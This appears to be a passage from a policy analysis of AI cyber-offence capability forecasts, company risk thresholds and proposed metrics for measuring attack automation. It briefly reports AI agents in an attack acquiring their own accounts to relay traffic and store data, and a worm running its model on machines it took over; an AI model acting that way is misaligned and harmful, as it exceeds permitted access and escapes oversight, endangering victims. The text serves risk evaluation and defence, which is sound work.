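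In March 2026, a simple extrapolation suggested that such agents might arrive between 2028 and 2030. It relied on METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every 7 months, and on UK AISI's original estimate of 8 months for hacking tasks. At the 8-month rate, five doublings from November 2025 would take until March 2029. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a revised rate of 4.7 months, which would bring that date forward to late 2027.

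Later events also make the 2028 to 2030 estimate look too late. UK AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's older cyber ranges, and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved Zero Energy on every attempt. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents found their own accounts for relaying traffic and storing data. Guan and colleagues' worm could run its model on computers it had taken over.

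But the range tests lasted hours or days, and no security team fought back. Public evidence doesn't yet show an agent keeping up an operation for months against people trying to remove it. An agent may be able to do each part of an OC3 operation long before it can sustain a whole one for months.

### What AI companies' thresholds measure

AI companies set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model reaches them. Irregular summarised three companies' thresholds shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

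OpenAI's "High" level covered models that could either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. Neither criterion required the model to complete a whole attack alone. OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex at this level as a precaution, without proof that it could automate attacks from start to finish.

Irregular describes Anthropic's thresholds as comparable. Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" assessed how far attackers could use a model to carry out operations with severe consequences, so they too mostly measured how much a model helps attackers.

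As Irregular describes them, none of the thresholds depends on what an attack costs or how many attacks one person can run at once. Suppose a new model is no better at hacking than the last one but costs a tenth as much to run. Its test scores would be the same, so it would stay on the same side of every threshold, but an attacker with a fixed budget could afford ten times as many operations. DeepMind's own researchers had proposed measuring costs in their bottleneck analysis.

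SaferAI objects that companies can interpret capability thresholds in different ways, or revise them when they become inconvenient. It also points out that companies can't use these thresholds to tell whether a safeguard has reduced the harm enough, because nobody has estimated the harm.

### Full autonomy and bottleneck steps

Irregular also criticizes the tests behind early risk frameworks for focusing on whether a model could carry out an entire intrusion without help, which it calls an "autonomy-first bias". Scores for completing the whole attack can hide progress on the steps that used to require an expert.

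In a hypothetical attack with five steps, last year's model could do one step and this year's can do four. Neither can do the fifth, so both complete 0% of attacks on their own. But if the four steps this year's model can do take 90% of the human time, a gang that does the fifth step itself can run up to ten times as many operations.

Irregular's example of such a step is a test called Spell Bound. The model has to work out an unusual method of signing digital messages from deliberately confusing code, find its mathematical flaw and forge signatures. This used to require a cryptography specialist. A gang that can give this work to a model no longer has to find one, even if people still do the rest of the attack.

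The criticism is sound, but counting automated steps can also mislead, since the remaining step may be the one that needs the gang's only expert. A step count also misses the effect of full autonomy, because an attack that needs no supervision is no longer limited by human time. Evaluators therefore need to record how much human time an attack still needs, whose time it is and when it is needed.

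### Quantities worth measuring

Most of the numbers missing from these estimates are measurable. The table suggests how.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per operation | Time every instruction, check and correction, and record the skill each one needs | Shows how many attacks a group's people allow |
| Simultaneous operations | Give one person more and more test networks until the success rate drops | Shows whether supervision or money is the limit |
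| Cost per success | Add up tokens, servers and labour for all attempts, including failures | Shows which targets are worth attacking |
| Visible mistakes per success | Count the actions that would have alerted a security team | Shows how far test results apply to defended networks |
| Shared failures | Run many copies, and several models, against the same targets | Shows how much repeated attempts help and how bad a bad year could be |
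| Losses by size of victim | Match insurance claims and incident reports to company size | Shows how quickly harm per success falls |

Evaluators could collect the first five on cyber ranges they already have. For example, UK AISI could ask one person to supervise 1, 10 and then 100 copies of Zero Energy. If the success rate held steady at 10 but halved at 100, analysts could estimate much more accurately how many attacks a small gang could run. Evaluators should repeat the test with a novice, because an expert may need far less time to notice that an agent has gone wrong.

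AI companies can use their own records to measure human involvement in real attacks. Sela found few prompts per target in one Cairn campaign, but prompt counts give only a rough idea of the hours a person worked, because an attacker might write a prompt in seconds or after an hour of reading. Measuring how long the attacker took to answer an agent's questions would help refine the estimate, although that time includes any the attacker spent asleep. Companies could publish totals for groups of cases without revealing how anyone got past their safeguards.

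Losses are harder to measure. Insurers know what their customers claim, but the smallest companies are the least likely to have insurance, and agents may make those companies worth attacking for the first time. A regular survey of small businesses about break-ins and their cost would fill part of that gap.

Analysts could then publish a forecast of each number at the start of the year and compare it with the result. If they forecast 250 attempts per gang and investigators found 1,500, they would know which assumption to correct, even if the total damage happened to match their forecast.
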